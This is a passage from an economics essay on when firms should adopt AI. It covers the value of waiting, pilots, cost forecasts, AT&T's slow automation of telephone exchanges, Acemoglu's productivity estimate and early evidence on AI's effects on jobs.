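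This option value can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects whose costs and benefits both change unpredictably. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the approach at book length in *Investment under Uncertainty*.

A vendor may soon sell an equally good AI system for almost nothing. If the chance of this within a year is p, a firm that waits avoids the build cost with probability p. Waiting then saves F × (d + p) / (1 + d) on average, which is the earlier formula with p in place of g. A firm that expects build costs to stay the same but sees a 50 percent chance of such a product therefore needs the same 16,500 invoices as one that expects costs to halve.

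Some uncertainty is a reason to start rather than wait. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, considers a project that pays $2.80 when finished. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50 percent chance of completing the project. Otherwise, a second phase costs another $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so a firm committed to finishing would lose $0.20 on average. But a firm that pays for the first phase and gives up if a second is needed makes an average profit of $0.40. The firm would learn nothing by waiting, because it can only find out how hard the project is by doing the work.

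A firm that doesn't know whether a model can read its suppliers' handwriting is in this second position and should probably run a cheap test. If it doesn't know what next year's software will cost, it can find out by waiting.

### Pilots, data and rivals

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) combines these ideas in a model where a firm can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. A deployed system starts saving money immediately but captures only a share ρ of later improvements in AI. A pilot saves no money while it runs, but what the firm learns from it makes a later system more valuable.

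Faster progress can make a firm less willing to deploy now. If running a full system teaches the firm nothing, this happens whenever the chance that it will want to adopt later is greater than ρ. Tewari illustrates the choice with invented numbers, in which AI is expected to improve by 80 percent and full deployment costs 2 units:

| Choice | Value if the system captures 20% of progress | Value if it captures 80% |
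|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −0.098 | 0.358 |
| Run a pilot | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Wait | 0.014 | 0.014 |

A system that can easily swap one AI model for another is therefore worth building much earlier. The economic model leaves out the option to pay for a rebuild after deployment, so it somewhat understates the value of deploying early. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

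The pilot is worth its cost only if its lessons still apply after a change of model. A list of the exceptions in suppliers' invoices will still be useful in two years, but instructions for working around one model's quirks probably won't be.

Starting early also lets a firm gather data from use, such as a clerk's corrections of the system's mistakes, which can serve as test cases for the next system. But a firm can often collect the data without a system. A factory can photograph its parts and record the inspectors' verdicts for a year while people still do all the inspecting. The need for data is therefore more a reason to start keeping records than to start building.

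A firm that waits can lose business to rivals, or lose the chance to invest at all. Pindyck's 1990 paper mentions a market with room for only one firm, where waiting may mean losing it. This risk matters much more to a vendor that hopes to sell one system to a whole industry than to a firm automating its own invoices, since cheaper paperwork wins few customers. For the firm with 10,000 invoices, the lost business would have to be worth more than $18,400 to outweigh the gain from waiting two years.

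### A forecast that has reached its first date

Svanberg and colleagues simulated how falling costs would affect automation with computer vision. They assumed that a task becomes worth automating as soon as a system costs less than the labor it replaces. Their simulation started from 2022, when the tasks worth automating accounted for 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks.

If costs fell by 50 percent a year, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026, though people would still have the advantage at some tasks in 2042. If costs fell by 10 percent a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042. These results fit the earlier estimate that costs would have to fall about fifteenfold before half of the work was worth automating. Halving costs every year reduces them sixteenfold in four years, while a 10 percent annual fall reduces them only about eightfold in 20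 years. The simulations also included a fall of 20 percent a year, which by the same arithmetic would make half of the work worth automating in about 2034.

Firms that follow the waiting rule would invest later than this. With the study's engineering costs, a five-year system life and costs that halve every year, a firm should wait about a year after the system first becomes profitable.

Svanberg and colleagues also simulated shared systems in which the work each system serves grows by 5, 10 or 20 percent a year. They found significant automation within a decade at 20 percent growth, but at 5 percent it would take decades to reach the full potential of sharing. This is because scale doubles in under 4 years at the higher rate and in 14 years at the lower one. They expected falling costs to contribute more to automation than sharing would.

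It is now possible to compare the cost forecast with what has happened, at least roughly:

| Part of the cost | What the study expected | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A fall of 22% a year | A much faster fall for a given level of AI ability |
| Labeled data | A fall, but hard to predict | General models need few or no labels for some tasks, but others still need them |
| Engineering | A fall, but hard to predict | Coding agents save hours, while engineers' pay has risen |
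| Testing, approval and reorganization | Mostly left out | Little evidence of a fall |

The total cost of a system eventually falls only about as fast as its slowest-falling component. Suppose a system costs $100,000, half for computing and half for engineering. Computing gets 90 percent cheaper every year and engineering 5 percent cheaper. The total falls by 48 percent in the first year, 13 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third, because by then almost all of the remaining cost is engineering. A firm that saw only the first year's fall might keep waiting for another as large, when later falls will be much smaller.

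Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 calculation with current costs. The lower estimate by Li and colleagues doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because they used a different method.

A rough check suggests that the 50 percent path is too optimistic for purpose-built systems. If costs had halved every year, the five-year engineering bill would have fallen from $2.87 million to about $180,000, or $39,000 a year. Cruickshank and Kohtz estimated that maintenance alone for one army vision model cost about $38,000 a year, not counting the cost of building it. But the 50 percent path may be too pessimistic for tasks that a general model can do from a few example photographs. Svanberg and colleagues expected progress in general models to slow, and that expectation now looks wrong.

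### Replacing telephone operators

AT&T took far longer to automate its telephone exchanges than the technology alone would suggest. Operators originally connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). About 32 percent of its network used dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last exchange to convert, on California's Santa Catalina Island, did so in 1978.

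AT&T was rich, made its own equipment and had tested mechanical switches since the early 1900s, so neither a lack of money nor a lack of information explains the delay. Large cities came first:

| First dial exchange | Average adult population of the cities in 1910 |
|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 18,000 |
| 1936–1940 | 9,000 |
| After 1940 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service. The share was 79 percent for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest.

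Fixed costs explain part of this pattern, but Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the savings also grew faster than the number of customers. A network with Q subscribers has Q × (Q − 1) / 2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. If the cost of manual switching depends on possible connections, a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much. The break-even size then depends on the square root of the fixed cost, so halving the fixed cost lowers the break-even size by only 29 percent. In the invoice example, halving the fixed cost halves the break-even volume. This difference would explain why better equipment took so long to reach small towns.

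The square is probably an exaggeration, because people don't call everyone they could. Across the country, the number of telephones grew about eightfold between 1902 and 1937, while the number of calls grew less than sevenfold. But calls in big cities took more work, since they often passed through two or three operators.

Some small exchanges had a reason to automate early. A few independent companies bought Strowger's switches for rural areas where they struggled to provide service around the clock. A night operator costs the same whether there are three calls or hundreds, so manual work can have a fixed cost too.

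AT&T waited 30 years to start automating even though its largest cities were already busy, so volume can't explain the delay. One reason is that AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found that the machines brought no real savings and no better service than operators provided. The other reason is that almost everything else in the business depended on the operators, who timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and handled emergencies. Mechanical switching also required new telephones, directories, wiring and sometimes buildings, and AT&T had to teach the public to dial.

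Even telephone numbers were a problem. In large cities a number consisted of an exchange's name and four digits, and callers couldn't dial a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits on the dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why such connections between tasks can block automation. Mechanizing one task reduces its cost but may make it fit badly with the tasks around it. If the poor fit costs more than the machine saves, automating that task alone won't pay however cheap the machine becomes. The firm has to change the other tasks as well, or redesign the machine to fit them.

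It is hard to say how much of the first 30 years was due to reorganization and how much to poor equipment, because AT&T worked on both at once. After 1919, the company developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange, and later conversions benefited from lessons learned in earlier ones. City size then became the best predictor of which cities converted next, but size and state together account for only about a quarter of the variation in whether a city had dial service by 1940. That may understate the role of size, since the calculation assumes a straight-line relationship, while adoption drops steeply after the largest cities.

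Regulation is another possible explanation, because AT&T was a monopoly and regulators had to approve its prices. But they also let it earn a return on its equipment, which gave it a reason to buy more. The state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia were just as slow to automate, taking from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

AT&T also had few rivals that could take its business while it waited. More competition might have led it to automate sooner, but would also have split the calls among several companies, leaving each with less volume to cover the cost of the switches. Feigenbaum and Gross think the second effect would probably have been stronger. They cite research finding that cement plants were less likely to install fuel-saving kilns when they faced more competition.

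## From single decisions to the whole economy

To forecast what AI will do to a whole economy, economists add up the savings from millions of individual decisions to automate. The best-known attempt, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

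### How the savings add up

The estimate relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. When one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, productivity rises by the percentage saved times that part's share of GDP. If invoice processing accounted for 1 percent of GDP and became 20 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.2 percent. For AI, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
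| Share of US tasks exposed to AI, weighted by pay | 20% |
| Share of exposed tasks on which AI would pay | 23% |
| Share of GDP affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Average saving in labor cost | 27% |
| Labor's share of income in the exposed industries | 53.5% |
| Average saving in total cost (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The exposed share comes from Eloundou and colleagues' data and includes only tasks in which AI could affect more than half of the activities. The 23 percent is Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision. The 27 percent is the average of the speed gains in two experiments, in which office workers wrote documents 40 percent faster with ChatGPT and customer service staff resolved problems 14 percent faster with an AI tool.

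An April 2024 draft put the gain at 0.71 percent, according to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The final version, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, puts it at 0.66 percent.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate further because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. About 73 percent of the exposed work is like this. If AI saves only 7 percent of labor costs on the rest, such as diagnosing patients, the total productivity gain is 0.53 percent. Acemoglu makes clear that the 7 percent is a guess. GDP would rise by more than productivity, by 0.93 to 1.16 percent, because firms would also invest more.

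### Replacing the 23 percent

The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of the share of exposed work on which AI pays, leaving everything else the same.

| Source of the estimate | Share that pays | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, each firm building alone | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Svanberg and colleagues, each firm building alone | 23% | 0.7% |
| Acemoglu's case with faster cost declines | 30% | 0.9% |
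| Svanberg and colleagues, bare-bones system | 49% | 1.4% |
| Svanberg and colleagues, one system for the whole economy | 88% | 2.5% |
| Every exposed task | 100% | 2.9% |

The forecast is modest even in the last row, because the exposed share and the saving per task limit it just as much as the 23 percent does.

The table also applies the average saving to every task. But a task that has only just become worth automating saves almost nothing, because the fixed cost takes up nearly all of the saving. Going from 23 to 30 percent would therefore add less than the table suggests. However, tasks that were already worth automating would save more as costs fell, which would raise the total.

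Another problem is that the forecast uses Svanberg and colleagues' 23 percent for the next ten years, although that figure describes what was worth automating at 2022 costs. In their simulations, a 20 percent annual fall in costs would bring the share to half by about 2034, which would double the productivity gain to 1.4 percent. Acemoglu considered even a 10 percent annual fall aggressive, because cheaper chips don't make programming or data cheaper. That argument is good for purpose-built systems but weak for tasks that a general-purpose model can do from written instructions.

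### Other objections to the estimate

The 23 percent estimate is for vision, but most of the exposed tasks involve language. The paper admits that this extrapolation "is not an innocuous step" and says no other estimate was available. The two numbers also describe different kinds of automation. If they didn't, I would worry less about the difference between vision and language than about how the numbers fit together.

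 The 23 percent concerns purpose-built systems that take over a task, while the 27 percent comes from people working with an assistant.

An assistant's fixed cost is per worker, so it might pay on nearly every exposed task, which gives the 2.9 percent in the last row. Purpose-built systems pay on fewer tasks but save more on each. If they took over 23 percent of the exposed work and saved 80 percent (an invented figure) of its labor cost, productivity would rise by about 2.0 percent. Either way, matching the two numbers gives a gain three or four times as large as the published one, provided that within ten years firms adopt everything that pays.

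Another objection is that Acemoglu's estimate fixes the saving per task at what the tools of 2023 could do. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) instead estimates how professionals' productivity rises with the computing used to train a model, and projects a gain of about 20 percent over a decade, some 30 times Acemoglu's figure. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that past automation helped mainly by moving work to machines that kept improving rapidly, and a saving measured in the first year does not include those later improvements.

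One argument against the most optimistic forecasts is that production has weak links, which are tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything else. If the tasks that make up 4.6 percent of GDP cost nothing, but all other work still had to be done at the old cost, output could rise by only about 4.8 percent. AI would have to spread to more tasks to have a much larger effect.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the estimate leaves out some of the ways AI can raise productivity, including new tasks. New tasks can matter even within ten years. According to figures in Esposito and Zhang, job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of American labor in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could add more, but warns that some would be harmful, such as manipulative advertising. In a very speculative example, the harmful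 tasks raise GDP by 2 percent but make people 0.72 percent worse off.

Multiplying averages also assumes that each task is separate, which isn't true of the chains of steps that Demirer and colleagues describe.

### Fixed costs in a model of the whole economy

Acemoglu takes the share of tasks that are profitable to automate from another study. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead derives this share from its model. It extends the standard task model by adding a fixed cost for each task, such as the cost of training or fine-tuning an AI model.

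AI's advantage at a task then depends on both scale and running costs, as in the invoice example. Lashkari and colleagues attribute about 63 percent of the variation in this advantage across tasks to scale.

A fixed cost also changes how firms grow. A firm that processes 10,000 invoices by hand spends $40,000. If its volume doubles, it can switch to the system and spend $59,400, which is only 48.5% more for twice the work. Larger firms therefore use more AI relative to labor, even when every firm faces the same prices.

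Lashkari and colleagues applied the model to computer vision. According to the March 2026 draft, they estimated training and inference costs from a fine-tuning experiment and used a language model to rate each task's complexity and tolerance for errors. They then fitted the model to the share of American firms that used computer vision in 2023 and projected it forward using the trend in computing prices.

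The model projects that 23 percent of firms, with 60 percent of employment, will have adopted computer vision by 2035. (Acemoglu's 23 percent is an unrelated figure, a share of pay.) The adopters would average about five times as many workers as the other firms. The 60 percent includes everyone who works at an adopting firm, and most of them may never have their own tasks automated.

### Wages and labor's share

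In the same projection, labor's share of income falls at first and later recovers because the elasticity of substitution changes. This elasticity measures how strongly firms replace labor with AI when AI gets cheaper. Suppose firms spend $80 on labor for every $20 on AI, and the price of AI halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, firms buy so much more AI that labor's share of the spending falls from 80 to 67 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the extra AI they buy doesn't offset its lower price, so labor's share rises to 85 percent.

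In the model, the elasticity starts above one and ends below it as AI gets cheaper, probably because early price cuts push many tasks past their break-even points. Later, fewer tasks are left to automate, and further cuts mostly reduce the bill for tasks AI already does.

In the March draft, real wages rise throughout, even while labor's share falls. Both can happen if output grows enough. For example, if output per worker rises from $100 to $110 and labor's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, pay per worker rises from $60 to $62.70. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that, under assumptions that include competitive markets, a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Even if both results hold, workers whose tasks firms automate may still be worse off.

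The size of the projected gain is much less certain than its direction. In the March draft, output rises by about 7 percent by 2075, while an earlier abstract listed by OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, gave about 18 percent. Even 7 percent looks high for vision alone, since Li and colleagues valued the vision tasks in their study at less than 4 percent of US pay. The earlier abstract covers 1,920 vision tasks, compared with 420 in Li and colleagues' study, which may explain part of the difference.

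The projection also depends on computing prices, although Svanberg and colleagues estimate that data and engineers cost far more than computing. If the costs of data and engineers fall slowly, adoption will come later than the model projects. But the model is fitted to actual adoption in 2023, which is a better basis than a single IBM project. Li and colleagues relied on that project and found that more than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing.

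### Automation that barely pays

Automation takes over work that people did (the displacement effect), but it also makes production cheaper and raises output, which increases demand for labor elsewhere (the productivity effect). Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argued in their 2019 paper that brilliant technologies threaten workers less than "so-so" ones, which displace people but hardly reduce costs. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks for people and slower productivity growth.

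Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* quotes Acemoglu on self-checkout machines and automated phone menus. At a self-checkout, customers scan the goods themselves, so the paid job disappears although much of the work remains.

Fixed costs make so-so automation common, because any firm just above its break-even volume is in this position. The invoice system gives these results at two volumes:

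| | 13,000 invoices a year | 50,000 invoices a year |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' hours saved | 1,083 | 4,167 |
| Firm's yearly gain | $2,200 | $99,500 |
| Gain per hour saved | $2 | $24 |

The smaller firm cuts more than half of a full-time job and gains almost nothing. The larger firm cuts four times as many hours but gains nearly $100,000, which it can use for lower prices, new staff or dividends.

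The economy can lose from automation that is profitable for a firm. If the clerk earns $40 an hour but could earn only $30 elsewhere, the firm's saving includes $10 an hour that the clerk loses. With the clerk's time valued at $30 an hour, the system saves $1.80 per invoice instead of $2.63. At 13,000 invoices a year, it costs society about $8,600 a year more than it saves, while the firm still gains $2,200.

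This may have happened on a large scale. Dizikes (2026) reports in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* that Acemoglu and Restrepo examined 500 demographic groups and 49 American industries from 1980 to 2016. They found that firms tended to automate the work of people who earned more than similar workers elsewhere, and estimate that this offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains. The figures cover earlier technologies, and AI may affect different workers.

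### How computing prices and review time set the limit

Esposito and Zhang, whose adoption rule appeared earlier, also worked out what it would do to total employment. Each task takes a person one hour, and tasks differ in how much computing they need. Firms automate every task that needs no more than

k* = γ × (1 − v) × w / p

where w is the hourly wage, v the hours of review and correction per task, p the price of computing and γ its efficiency. At $40 an hour and 15 minutes of review, a firm can spend up to $30 on computing. If review takes 54 minutes, it can spend only $4. Cutting that review to 48 minutes would double the limit to $8, which has the same effect as halving the price of computing. When review is already short, the same six minutes matter much less.

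The price p isn't fixed, because firms bid up the price of computing as they automate more. In the model, consumption is 8.0 percent higher after 15 years if the supply of computing expands easily, and 5.7 percent higher if it expands only with difficulty.

Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50 percent improvement in computing efficiency, together with a fall in the effort needed to start new products. The table shows the effect on paid hours of work.

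| Case | Lowest point | Time to recover | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden improvement, firms expand at once | −0.07% | 4 years | +0.27% |
| Sudden improvement, firms expand slowly | −4.6% | 3 years | +0.32% |
| Improvement spread over seven years, firms expand slowly | −0.23% | 7 years | +0.32% |

Hours worked fall sharply only when AI improves suddenly and firms need time to find customers for extra output. Hours then recover as existing firms grow and new products arrive. But if people respond to higher incomes by choosing more leisure, hours are still about 0.5 percent lower after 15 years, even though people consume more.

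The adoption rule leaves out fixed costs. Adding the fixed costs from *AI and Scale* would presumably slow adoption among small firms and make a sudden fall in hours less likely.

### When each firm's choice depends on the others

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, consider local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI. Each firm can keep a team of specialists who work with the AI or let the AI replace much of the team. The team costs the same however much work comes in, while the firm pays for AI by use, so a firm keeps its team only when it has enough work to justify the fixed cost. This is the reverse of the invoice example, where the machine had the fixed cost.

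Workers spend part of their wages locally, so each team supports other firms' sales. Fees for AI go to a supplier outside the region. In a hypothetical example, a full team costs $300,000 a year. With the team, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. If AI replaces the whole team, the firm keeps 60 cents, because it needs more AI and offers a less valuable service. Customers from outside the region spend $900,000 at each firm, and workers spend half their wages at local firms, whose owners live elsewhere.

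| What the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $1,050,000 | $645,000 | $630,000 |
| Automate | $900,000 | $510,000 | $540,000 |

A firm does best to keep its team if the others keep theirs, and to automate if the others automate. Every firm earns $105,000 less when they all automate than when they all keep their teams, but no firm can get the others to keep theirs by acting alone. If fewer than two thirds of firms have teams, those that still do gain by automating.

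Expectations also matter, because rebuilding a team takes time. From the same starting point, firms may automate if they expect local demand to shrink and rebuild if they expect it to grow. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms make payments to firms with teams until the teams are back. Flexible wages make the trap less likely, but neither they nor local ownership always removes it.

The trap requires fairly particular conditions. In this example, it exists only if outside customers spend between $850,000 and $1 million per firm. Below that range, every firm automates whatever the others do, and above it, every firm keeps its team. Local demand would also hold up if displaced workers quickly found equally good jobs nearby. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many regions meet these conditions.

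Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that imports its AI. In their model, displaced workers' real wages may fall when AI is cheap and firms adopt it, and fall again if a supplier with market power later raises the price.

### Productivity so far

Acemoglu's forecast amounts to about 0.06 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. That is too small to detect in national statistics, where growth often changes by a full percentage point from one year to the next. A gain of 20 percent over a decade would add about 1.8 points a year, which would be easy to see if it lasted. But the J-curve described earlier means even a large gain could stay hidden while firms reorganize.

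AI use is already broad but still shallow. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, more than a fifth of workers use AI on over 40 percent of tasks, but more than half use it on fewer than 3 percent. That implies AI is used in at least 8 percent of all worker-task combinations, more than the 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's calculation. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a worker who occasionally asks a chatbot for help counts as a user but may save very little time.

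Firms spend on AI before they see the returns, and in 2025 the spending was outpacing them. Lenzu (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that in the third quarter of that year America's largest technology firms invested more than they earned from operations for the first time.

### Jobs so far

AI has had little visible effect on total employment. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries through the first quarter of 2026 and found no clear link between exposure to language models and either job losses at existing workplaces or openings of new ones. More exposed industries lost slightly more jobs at existing workplaces, but the difference was well within the margin of error. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), which they cite, ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after adoption.

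These results are evidence against a sudden 4.6 percent fall in hours, but as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge, they can't distinguish a 0.23 percent fall from no effect. They also don't show whether new firms will make up for lost jobs. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI helps most with starting a business, but many new firms have no employees yet.

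The clearest losses are among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, mainly where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. By August 2026, a monthly tracker from the data company Revelio Labs showed a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers and 7 percent for workers of all ages. These figures compare groups of workers, so they don't measure how many jobs the economy has lost.

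Firms may be adjusting to AI by cutting hiring more than by laying off workers. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, described a survey in September 2025 in which firms in the region reported very few layoffs due to AI but expected to hire fewer people because of it, especially college graduates. A study of nearly all American job postings up to March 2025, also cited by Esposito and Zhang, found that postings for routine roles fell by 13 percent after ChatGPT appeared, while those for analytical, technical and creative roles rose by 20 percent.
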